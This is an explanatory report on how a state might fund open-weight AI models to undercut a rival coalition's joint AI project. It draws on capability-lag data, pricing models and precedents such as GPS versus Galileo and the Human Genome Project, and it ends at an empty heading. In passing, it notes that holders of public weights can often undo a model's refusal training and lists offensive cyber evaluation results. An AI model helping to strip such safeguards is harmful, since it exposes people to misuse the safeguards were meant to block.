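# State-funded open-weight AI as a way to undercut a rival coalition's joint project

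## Open weights, joint AI projects and the states outside them

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training, so that anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt it. Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and sells access. A state that wanted to hurt a seller of closed models could fund open-weight ones, or direct companies to publish them, so that the free models lower the price of the paid ones.

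Companies sell today's frontier AI models, the best in existence. In future, a joint project that several states fund and govern together might sell them too. A state outside that coalition could try to build comparable models alone, accept the members' terms, or give strong models away and so make the members' investment worth less. No state has yet had to choose, because no joint project has reached the frontier. Most of the evidence about giving models away comes from the open-weight models that Chinese companies have released, beginning with DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and continuing with the Chinese government's support.

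### What a published model is

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is an enormous collection of numbers called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, the model takes in vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of weights, until the model predicts text well enough to write it. The developer pays for this before anyone uses the model. After that, a computer has to run each user's question through the weights, and somebody has to pay for the chips and electricity. Training costs the same however many people use the model, while the cost of serving grows with every question. A developer who publishes the weights gives away the trained model, and whoever runs a copy pays to serve it.

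"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese developers, describes release as a gradient and notes that few developers also publish their training data and code. The recipient can therefore run and alter a model without knowing how its makers produced it. Licences also vary. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, whereas Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, classes the first Kimi K2 model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI as "restricted use". A company that publishes one model can also keep the next one closed. Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025 but two months later offered the bigger Qwen3-Max only as a paid service.

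Running a model requires hardware even when its weights are free. Moonshot's Kimi K3, unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a personal computer, so most users of such a model will pay a cloud company to run it. This can suit the developer. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing the weights would let the model spread on machines that other firms had already bought.

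Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists what the developer of a closed model can do after release: watch for misuse, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Those options are gone once the weights are public, since anyone can copy the files, share them and run them unmonitored on private machines. People who hold the weights can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The sponsor, meaning the state that pays for or directs the release, therefore cannot take a model back if it regrets releasing it, and a rival cannot get the model withdrawn through bargaining or threats. They can negotiate only over future releases.

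### What a joint project would be

Advocates of joint AI projects tend to model them on older international bodies such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European states fund together. *Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI controlled by its member countries. Membership would start with the states of the EU and the European Economic Area, along with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, leaving out the United States and China. The blueprint puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. Most of the money would come from the EU, the member countries and private partners, with some from licensing technology and renting out computing capacity. The goal is an institution that could one day work on the world's most advanced AI systems,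 though it is not expected to do so from the start.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) puts the United States at the centre instead. The research group calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI" and defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would buy shares and earn returns on them. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders would hold 15% between them, and later members, including companies, could buy another 23% in stages. The last 10% would go to countries "in good standing".

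Under the plan, an outside country earns good standing by agreeing not to train frontier models of its own. In return it gets cheap restricted access to the project's models, a small share of the equity, the right to trade in AI products and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refuse lose all AI-related trade with the members. Forethought would encourage China to join but leaves it off the list of founders because it assumes Washington would not accept it. If China stayed out and kept publishing strong models, it would lose good standing and the benefits meant to placate it. The project could release its own weights only with two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, while a single outside government could release its weights without such approval. Forethought presents all this as work in progress and expects many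 of the details to be wrong.

The original Intelsat faced a rival system from an outside state, the Soviet Union. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global system of communications satellites. Members put in capital, paid for what they used and received a return. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but concluded that their technology was not good enough and settled for the best terms they could get. The Soviet Union launched its rival, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed tiny. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, until domestic satellites, regional systems and finally fibre-optic cables forced its prices down. Its members privatised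 it in 2001. Intelsat is only partly useful as a precedent for open-weight AI, because neither the Soviet Union nor anyone else could give away a satellite network for others to copy.

### No joint project at the frontier yet

As of December 2026, no group of states runs a frontier AI project together. American companies hold all the highest scores in Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison.

The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the French presidency announced on 2 December 2026 in *Europe Launches EFAI*. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland will set up a non-profit laboratory with the European Commission's backing. The organisers value the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American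 chipmaker AMD, have pledged €800 million of that over five years, part of it in computing time and engineering help rather than cash. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models.

Those hours would keep about 11,400 processors busy around the clock. The Centre for Future Generations says private companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 advanced AI chips in early 2025. The funding is also modest, at around a thirtieth of what the centre thought a CERN for AI would need. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a lab for frontier models, but Libnanews reports rather different research aims: models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for science. The lab should begin operating in the second quarter of 2027.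 Its founders speak of open science but have not said under what licence, if any, they will publish models. If they gave their models away, a rival offering free models could do little to undercut them.

China has its own grouping. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reported that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to the state news agency, the organization's purpose is to help poorer countries keep pace with AI. That stated purpose does not include jointly building a frontier model.

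### How far open models trail the frontier

How much a free model could hurt a joint project depends first on the lag between a capability's first appearance in any model and its appearance in an open-weight one.

In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the world's leading models. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, and it averaged four months. This test was lenient, because they recalculated the index on many random resamplings of the benchmark data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at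 least 5% of them. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, shows why the choice matters. It scores 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). But the margins of error on K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap so widely that one could reasonably call them level.

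Edwards and Emberson think their figure, if anything, understates the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public tests. The leading developers of closed models also do not always release their best ones. The lag varies by task. Epoch AI's collection of findings, *Open-weight models*, puts it at about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly.

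AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only hacking skills. Its researchers gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 of June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

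The two studies found opposite trends. Epoch AI's gap has widened slightly from its previous estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. AISI sees the gap narrowing from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. They may differ partly because AISI compares release dates, whereas Epoch AI's lag grows every day that the frontier moves and no new open model appears. AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

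A later test supports the warning. AISI and its American counterpart jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and, according to The Decoder, found it the strongest open-weight model on offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models. K3 looks much closer to them in general ability, and Xinhua reports that it ranked third on an independent index. A fair working estimate is that open-weight models currently match the general ability of closed ones after four to seven months, though the lag could be longer for the abilities governments care about most.

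### The Chinese developers

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that publish capable models. Five come up most often:

- DeepSeek is a startup in Hangzhou whose R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, so alarmed investors that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.
- Alibaba, the technology group, has its own cloud business and makes the Qwen models, which in September 2025 overtook those of the American company Meta as the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.
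- Moonshot AI, a startup in Beijing, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models, some of them with Tsinghua University.
- MiniMax is another of the young companies that the Chinese press and investors group together as AI "tigers".

The table lists some of their open-weight releases. Epoch AI supplies the scores and most of the dates up to April 2026. The last entry comes from *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, that calls Kimi K3.1 Pro the largest open model in the world.

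| Weights released | Model | Developer | Epoch AI score, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | – |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 140.6 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | 145.8 |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 141.4 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 145.6 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 148.2 |
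| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 146.6 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 151.6 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | – |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | – |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | – |

Moonshot's models gained 11 points in the nine months from K2 to K2.6. The best closed models gained about ten over much the same period, so the gap barely changed.

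All of this evidence concerns Chinese companies competing with American companies. Moonshot had commercial reasons to publish K3, including a shortage of chips, regardless of what its government wanted. The American companies have to earn their money back from customers or investors. A coalition of states could fund a loss-making project from public budgets for years, require its ministries to use the product, or keep the free models out of its markets. No Chinese developer has yet had to compete with such a coalition.

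## What makes an open release a spoiler

Moonshot had its own commercial reasons to publish Kimi K3. Even if the Chinese government also hoped that K3 would hurt American companies, that hope alone had no effect on the release. A definition of a spoiler has to separate releases like K3 from those a state brings about in order to damage a rival.

A spoiler release is an open-weight release that meets three conditions:

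- A state pays for it or directs a company to make it.
- Without the state, the model would have come out later, been weaker or stayed closed.
- Harm to a rival is one of the state's reasons.

The state can pay through grants, cheap computing power or guaranteed purchases. General support, such as a tax credit open to every company that does research, counts only if it changes what a developer publishes. Whether a release is a spoiler does not depend on whether it hurts a competitor.

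### Would the state pay if the rival did not exist?

A quick test that follows from the definition is whether the outside state would still pay for the same model, just as early and with the weights public, if the joint project had never existed. If it would not, the project explains at least part of the spending.

Suppose a release costs the state $1 billion. The state values the benefits to its own companies and researchers at $800 million, and the damage to the joint project at $300 million. It funds the release because the total value, $1.1 billion, exceeds the cost, but it would not do so if the joint project didn't exist. In general, if the release costs C and the state values the damage at H and everything else at B, the damage changes the decision when B is less than C and B + H is at least C.

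If B alone covers the cost, the state passes the test however much it values the damage. The test therefore misses some spoilers, because under the definition harm need only be one of the reasons. The test works better when applied to the size and timing of the spending. A state that would have paid for a modest model anyway may pay extra for a stronger one, or to get the same one six months sooner, and the test can then be applied to the extra spending.

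A release is not necessarily a spoiler just because the state would not have funded it without the joint project. An outside state might fund open models because it fears that the coalition will cut it off from the best AI. Without the project, it would have no such fear and might spend nothing. But its aim is a secure supply, and it gains nothing from the project's losses.

Economists who study predatory pricing, which means cutting prices to drive out a competitor, have a way around this problem. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2019) uses two older definitions, both of which call a price predatory if it would not have been worth charging but for its effect on the chance that the rival leaves the market. For comparison, Ordover and Willig (1981) assume that the rival is certain to survive, while Cabral and Riordan (1997) assume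 that its chance of leaving is the same whatever the price. Both comparisons still include the rival. The test for open models can be improved in the same way, by keeping the joint project and considering whether the state would still fund the release if it took nothing from the project's income or lead, as the fearful state would.

Besanko and his co-authors also show why motives are hard to untangle. In their model two firms compete, and each firm's costs fall as it makes more sales and gains experience. A firm sets its price so that

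marginal revenue − marginal cost + A + qD = 0

A is what the firm gains in future by making the next sale and learning from it. D is what it gains by stopping the rival from making that sale and learning from it, and q is the probability that the rival would make the sale if the firm did not. Both A and D push the price down. A firm that charges very little may therefore be building up its own strength, holding back its rival, or both. Besanko and colleagues concede that the line between predation and ordinary competition can be drawn in many places.

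A free open-weight model can attract users and outside improvements for a country's developers, and it can also deprive a rival coalition's joint project of customers. The release is a spoiler only if the state intends the second effect. An observer can't tell this from the release alone, because in both cases it is a strong model that is free to download.

### Spoilers in peace processes

The word "spoiler" comes from research on civil wars. The political scientist Stephen John Stedman made it a technical term in a 1997 article. A later version, *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000), defines spoilers as leaders and parties who believe that an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview and interests, and who use violence to undermine it. Jonas Savimbi, for instance, rejected the result of Angola's UN-monitored elections in 1992 and returned to war, and about 300,000 people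 died.

Stedman argues that spoilers exist only once there is a peace process to undermine. Likewise, a state that published models before anybody planned a joint project was not trying to spoil that project, although it may have been trying to hurt somebody else.

Stedman's spoilers intend harm, as does a state that releases a model to undercut a rival project, but they need not be states and they publish nothing. Later writers broadened the term. GSDRC's *Peace building and spoilers*, a summary of an article from the journal Conflict, Security and Development, includes governments among the potential spoilers and covers "various means", not only violence.

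Stedman's most useful distinction is between limited, greedy and total spoilers. A limited spoiler has a particular demand, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, and may join the peace if it gets that. A total spoiler wants all the power and will accept no compromise. A greedy spoiler falls between them, wanting more when the likely losses and risks are low and less when they are high. An outside state that sponsors open models because it wants access to the coalition's best systems is a limited spoiler, and the coalition could satisfy it by granting that access. A state that wants the project to fail would accept the access and keep sponsoring open models.

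Stedman criticizes peacemakers for using inducements by default, without working out which type of spoiler they face. Forethought's offer of cheap access and equity to countries in good standing is an inducement in Stedman's sense. He also describes a tougher alternative, the "departing train", in which the process goes ahead on schedule without anyone who has not joined.

Here, "spoiler" describes what the sponsor is doing to its rival and leaves open whether the world is worse off. The word doesn't carry the same association as in Stedman's work, where spoilers start wars, because a spoiler release gives people a useful product for free.

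### Predatory pricing and raising rivals' costs

A predatory pricer loses money now to earn more later. Areeda and Turner's 1975 article *Predatory Pricing and Related Practices under Section 2 of the Sherman Act*, which assessed the practice by comparing a firm's prices with its costs, shaped how American courts treat it. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 1993 ruling in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, an accuser must prove both that the price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the firm had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses.

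Predatory pricing claims usually fail because the plaintiff can't show that the accused company could recoup its losses. The cigarette maker Liggett lost a case in which it accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes at a loss to make Liggett raise its own prices. Brown & Williamson had only 11–12% of the market, so its competitors would have received most of the extra profit if prices rose. To recover each $1 it lost, it would have had to raise profits across the industry by about $9.

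Open-weight models fit this test badly. A price of zero is far below cost if training is included, but not clearly below the cost of supplying one more copy, which is almost nothing. The sponsor also could not recoup its losses by raising the price later, because users would already have the weights. An oil exporter that floods the market, as Saudi Arabia has done, can later cut production to push prices back up.

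A company in that position would have wasted its money. A state might not see it that way, because its goal could be to leave the coalition poorer and with a smaller lead. The court could dismiss most accusations of predatory pricing as implausible because a firm needs its money back. That is the best reason to doubt that anyone would sponsor such a release, but it doesn't apply to a state, whose sponsorship has to be judged on other grounds, such as how long its budget can bear the expense.

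Predatory pricing shares a spoiler release's motive of harming a competitor, but it does not involve a state. The U.S. Supreme Court has said that even "pure malice" towards a competitor does not by itself break American antitrust law, which protects competition and not particular competitors. The court added that failed predation is generally good for consumers, who get the low prices and never face the high ones. Users of a spoiler release would be in much the same position.

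Predatory pricing cuts a rival's revenue. A firm can instead raise the rival's costs. Salop and Scheffman (1983) consider this tactic more credible than predatory pricing in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. It can be profitable even if the rival stays in business, because a rival with higher costs soon produces less, and the firm can then charge more or sell more. The firm doesn't have to take a short-run loss or have more money than the rival. For example, a dominant firm might press for a compulsory product standard that it already meets and its smaller competitors do not.

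A firm that raises its rivals' costs intends harm, but the strategy doesn't require a state or a release. Buyers generally pay more as a result, while an open-weight release lets them pay less. But the two strategies can overlap. Salop and Scheffman list research races among the ways to raise a rival's costs, and a sponsor that published a better model every few months might force a joint project to spend more on research to keep its customers. Salop and Scheffman also point out that a threat is easier to believe when the firm cannot undo the action, and nobody can undo the publication of weights.

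### Dumping and cheap complements

A government that felt injured by a subsidised free model would probably accuse the sponsor of dumping. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Implementation of Article VI* defines dumping more narrowly, as exporting a product for less than the comparable price at home. To act against dumping, a country must also show that the imports injured its own producers. Dumping requires none of the three conditions. The exporter's motive doesn't matter, and the exporter need not have received any money from a state.

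A spoiler release might not count as dumping, because if the weights are free everywhere, the export price and the home price are both zero. When a product has no ordinary sales at home, the anti-dumping agreement allows officials to compare the export price with the cost of production plus reasonable expenses and profit. By that test almost any free model would look dumped, including one that a company published for purely commercial reasons. The rules were also written for products that cross a border and can be charged a duty, and a file on a public website doesn't fit either condition well.

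The agreement is more helpful on what counts as an injury, which includes falling sales, profits and market share, lower returns on investment and a reduced ability to raise capital. It also bars officials from blaming the imports for damage from other causes, such as weak demand or the producers' own technology. Both points apply when judging how a free competitor affected a joint project.

Companies often give software away for the more ordinary reason that it increases demand for something else they sell. *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), by the programmer Joel Spolsky, explains this through complements, which are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. When one becomes cheaper, people want more of the other, so a company gains if the complements to its product cost as little as possible. Netscape gave away its web browser to sell server software. IBM spent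 millions on open-source software, such as the Linux operating system, because it was turning into a consulting firm, and clients who paid less for software had more to spend on consultants.

A company that gives away a complement to its product can ruin a competitor that lives by selling that complement, but it profits from extra sales of its own product whether or not the competitor suffers. This strategy involves neither a state nor an intent to harm. A state can follow the same logic, and might sponsor free models to help its companies sell more chips, phones or robots. It would fail the third condition unless it also wanted to hurt someone.

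Spolsky cites Sun Microsystems as a company that got this wrong. Sun sold computers, yet it promoted Java, a technology that let the same program run on anyone's machine and so made Sun's computers easier to replace. A state that funds open models could make a similar mistake if its own companies hoped to earn money from closed ones.

### Free GPS and the plan for Galileo

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, is the nearest precedent for a free product undercutting a multistate project. The US Department of Defense began developing it in the 1970s for its own forces and paid for the satellites. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to open the system to civilians. A 1996 presidential policy committed the United States to providing a civilian signal worldwide without direct user fees. Its stated aims included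 promoting GPS as an international standard and encouraging private investment in American GPS technology.

The European Commission proposed Galileo, a European satellite navigation system under civilian control, in 1999. The plan depended on commercial revenue. According to Inside GNSS's *European Court of Auditors Lambastes Galileo Satellite Navigation Program*, a private operator was to cover two-thirds of the cost of deploying the system and then run it at a profit. By 2007 the negotiations with industry had failed.

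Free GPS clearly weakened Galileo's business case, but the evidence does not show that it caused the deal to fail. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* says that a free competitor forced Galileo's operators to lower their forecasts of commercial revenue, but gives no figure. The Commission's own explanation, in a summary published by the European Parliament, lists disputes over who would get the industrial work, a mistaken belief that private firms would take on the market risk, disagreement over the risk of design faults, the technical difficulty of the programme and weak public governance. It does not mention GPS. A free signal would still have affected the market risk, because investors have good reason to avoid a business whose customers can already get something similar for nothing.

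The project lost its private funding, and Science|Business' *Stay away from big infrastructure projects, Commission told*, reporting on the same audit, says the failure to agree with industry set the technology back five years. By the end of 2008, Galileo had no operational satellites, and the estimated cost of developing and validating the system had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion. Given the Commission's list, GPS can explain only part of these setbacks.

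Galileo survived because governments replaced the private investors. In May 2007, the European Commission proposed that the public sector pay for all the initial infrastructure and leave only the operation to a private company, according to SpaceRef's *Galileo at the crossroads*. The Commission's *Progressing Galileo* (2007) says that the member states' ministers ended the talks with industry that June and accepted that Galileo would need more public funding. They wanted more from Galileo than revenue. Communication networks and electricity grids use satellite signals to keep time, and a second system would end their dependence on a single source, according to the Commission's *Annexes to COM(2007)534* (2007). Galileo began its first services in December 2016, and its basic signal is free as well.

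GPS meets the first two conditions, since a state paid for it and nobody else would have built it. It fails the third because the United States had promised free civilian access long before the Commission proposed Galileo, so it would have paid for GPS whether or not Galileo existed.

A later decision is harder to classify. In May 2000, fifteen months after the Commission's proposal, the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal. A better free signal made Galileo less attractive to paying customers, and some American officials opposed the European system. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers about it in December 2001, but he objected that Galileo's signals might overlap with military ones. The United States had also announced in 1996 that it intended to end the degradation within ten years, so Galileo affected at most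 the date.

### The Human Genome Project and Celera

With the Human Genome Project, the multistate side gave its product away, and its rival was a company. The US government launched the project in 1990 to read the full sequence of human DNA, and laboratories in six countries eventually took part. Governments paid for most of it, although the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, funded much of the British share. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the project's leaders agreed to publish new stretches of sequence daily, for anyone to use.

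In May 1998 Celera, a company led by the biologist Craig Venter, announced that it would sequence the human genome within three years and sell subscriptions to its database. The Wellcome Trust increased its funding for the public project within days, and the project sped up. By March 1999 it was promising a working draft in the spring of 2000, whereas it had earlier planned to finish the whole sequence in 2005. The two sides announced their drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

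Celera lost its intended business because few customers would keep paying for a sequence that was becoming available for free. Its shares fell by about a fifth on one day in March 2000, when President Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, called for open access to the raw data. Venter left in January 2002 as the company turned to developing drugs. Celera gave up selling subscriptions and put its sequence in the public domain in 2005. The company lasted until 2011, when Quest Diagnostics, a chain of medical laboratories, bought it.

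The free data also helped Celera, which combined the public sequence with its own to produce its draft genome. A joint AI project could likewise use a sponsor's models by studying their design or building on their weights.

The original Human Genome Project was not a spoiler, because governments had funded it for eight years and adopted the policy of daily publication before Celera existed. Its later acceleration is harder to classify. The public laboratories would not have rushed out a draft in 2000 without Celera, so the extra effort fails the simple test of whether it would have happened without the rival. It probably passes the better test, which is whether its backers would still have got what they wanted if the rival had lost nothing. John Sulston, who led the British laboratory, objected to a company controlling access to the human genome. He would have been satisfied if the public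 could get the data freely, even if Celera had kept all its subscribers. Others may have cared more about winning the race, and for them Celera's defeat was part of the appeal.

Timing alone proves little about a government's motive. If a government doubled its spending on open models a week after a coalition announced a joint project, it might be trying to wreck the project or to make sure it had a model of its own. Documents that set out its reasons would help to distinguish the two, as would its reaction if the coalition offered it secure access.

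### Meta's Llama

Before Chinese developers took the lead in open-weight models, the best-known ones came from Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and within about a week copies were circulating online. Starting with Llama 2, released that July, most businesses could use the models commercially for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask permission, because Meta was reluctant to help its largest competitors.

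Meta paid for Llama, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to models, so publishing them cost it less than it would cost a company that sold access. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology, because he had been frustrated by Apple's control over what Meta could offer on phones. This is close to Spolsky's argument, since Meta earns its money from ads and benefits if the AI inside its apps is cheap.

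OpenAI and other sellers of closed models presumably lost some customers to Llama and had less room to raise prices. Llama's effect is hard to measure because these companies were also cutting prices to compete with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic still build some of the strongest models.

Llama was not a spoiler release, whatever Zuckerberg thought of his competitors, because no state paid for it or ordered it. If the US government had given Meta $1 billion towards Llama 3 in the hope of hurting Chinese developers, the model still would not have been a spoiler, because Meta was going to publish it anyway. It would have been one if Meta had decided to keep Llama 3 closed and the government had paid it to publish for the same reason.

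## How a free model limits a rival's prices and its lead

A strong free model can lower the price that customers will pay for a joint project's own model, and it can shorten the project's lead over countries that previously had nothing comparable. Either can happen without the other. The project could lose its lead even if it sold nothing, and even if it stayed a year ahead, it might have to cut its prices for work that last year's models do well enough.

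### The price ceiling

Imagine a user who can give a task to a closed model or to an open-weight one. The closed model costs P, the price its seller sets. The open model costs s, its serving cost. The finished task is worth V to the user if the closed model does it and W if the open one does. The user comes out ahead by V − P with the closed model and by W − s with the open one, and so pays for the closed model only if V − P is at least as large as W − s. Rearranged, that gives

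P ≤ s + (V − W)

The price ceiling is therefore the open model's serving cost plus the difference in value between the two models.

Suppose a task is worth $10 to a user when the closed model does it and $8 when the open one does, and the open model costs $0.50 to serve. The user gains $7.50 by using the open model, so the most the closed model can sell for is $2.50, which is the $0.50 serving cost plus the $2 difference in value. If a new open model costs the same to serve but does the task well enough to be worth $9.50, that ceiling drops to $1.

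The seller's margin falls faster than its price. If the closed model also costs $0.50 to serve, an open model that is 19% more valuable reduces the most that each task can contribute towards development from $2 to $0.50, a fall of three quarters. If the closed model cost $1.20 to serve, its seller would now lose money on this task.

The values V and W cover everything the user cares about, including speed, reliability and legal recourse. The cost of switching also matters, so a company that would have to spend $1,000 to move 1,000 tasks to the open model would tolerate a price $1 higher per task.

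### Tasks that only the closed model can do

An open model that fails at a task doesn't limit what the seller of a closed model can charge for it. Unless another closed model or a human worker would do the task for less, the user's only alternative is to leave it undone, so the seller can charge up to the full $10. The same is true if the open model's result is worth less than it costs to run the model, because nobody would run it.

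Most customers have some tasks that an open model can do and some that it can't. Suppose a project's customers bring it 100 tasks. Open models limit the price it can charge to $2.50 on 80 of them. No open model can do the other 20, which are worth $10 each to customers. Serving a task costs the project $0.50, and it charges one price for everything. It makes a profit of $200 if it sells all 100 at $2.50, but only $190 if it sells just the 20 hard ones at $10, so it chooses $2.50.

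Now a better open model lowers the price ceiling on the 80 easy tasks to $1. Selling everything at $1 would make only $50 in profit, so the project raises its price to $10 and gives up the easy tasks. It loses 80% of its business but only 5% of its profit. Anyone who looked only at the price would think the free model had done the project no harm. A seller that charged separately for easy and hard tasks would lose more, with profit falling from $350 to $230.

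Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that by July 2026 companies were already giving routine jobs, such as summarising documents and answering customers, to cheap models and keeping expensive ones for the hardest problems. One investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, though that is a guess. Inc. Russia reports that the delivery company DoorDash sends some simple tasks to Kimi, and that the chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, says the company halved its AI spending by moving to Kimi and GLM.

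### What a release does to a lead

Suppose a joint project is six months ahead of the sponsor and three years ahead of a third country. When the sponsor publishes its best model, the project's lead over the third country shrinks to six months, as long as that country has the chips to run the model. The project's lead over the sponsor stays at six months, because the sponsor already had the model. At first, then, a release helps everyone except the sponsor catch up, so a coalition that cared only about staying ahead of the sponsor would lose little.

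Besides the capability itself, a release gives people methods to study and a base to build on. K3 has two new design features that other developers can examine. Together AI's *Kimi K3* describes both as changes to how information flows through the model. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, has given the example of a startup that trains a specialised legal assistant on top of K2.

The sponsor may benefit later from what others do with its model. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a discussion paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, describes how Chinese developers build on one another's releases and so avoid paying for the same work several times. But Yang, whom the paper also cites, said in August 2025 that publishing weights does not help improve the base model, though it can bring in customers.

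After a free model is released, the project still has its chips, staff, unpublished methods and the model it is currently training. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so each new closed model restores the lead for a while, unless outsiders can quickly copy it through distillation (training on its outputs). *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by a Bank of Italy researcher, gives an example. When Moonshot unveiled K3 in July 2026, the model ranked third on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. A few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which ranked first. Some commentators suspect that American developers hold finished models in reserve for such moments, but no public evidence confirms it. If they do, their lead is longer than it appears from released models.

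### From lower revenue to less research

The price ceiling could also shorten the lead indirectly. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that pressure on American developers' revenue leaves them less able to pay for the next generation of research, which narrows the capability gap that justifies their high prices. A better open model would lower the ceiling, so the seller would earn less, run fewer experiments, and improve its next model by less than it otherwise could. That would reduce the difference in value, V − W, and lower the ceiling again.

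A company can interrupt this process by spending investors' money. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus for its public share offering, so a bad year for sales would not stop its research. But Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, as Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports. That equals 13 years of revenue at the rate it was earning in the third quarter of 2026.

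Investors also have to believe that the revenue will come. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its finances. A free model that held down Anthropic's prices for several years could therefore seriously damage its research.

The indirect route fails to slow the project if treasuries fund it and are willing to cover the lost revenue. Suppose a joint project spends $10 billion a year and expects to earn $3 billion of that from sales. If a free model cuts its sales to $1 billion, the members have to find another $2 billion, and if they do, the research goes ahead as planned. The research might even speed up if the members' parliaments respond to a strong foreign model by spending more.

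The effect of a low price ceiling on a project would depend on how the project is funded. The Centre for Future Generations' project would earn only part of its budget, so the ceiling would matter less to it than to Forethought's project, whose shares would become harder to sell, particularly to companies.

### What R1 and K3 cost to use

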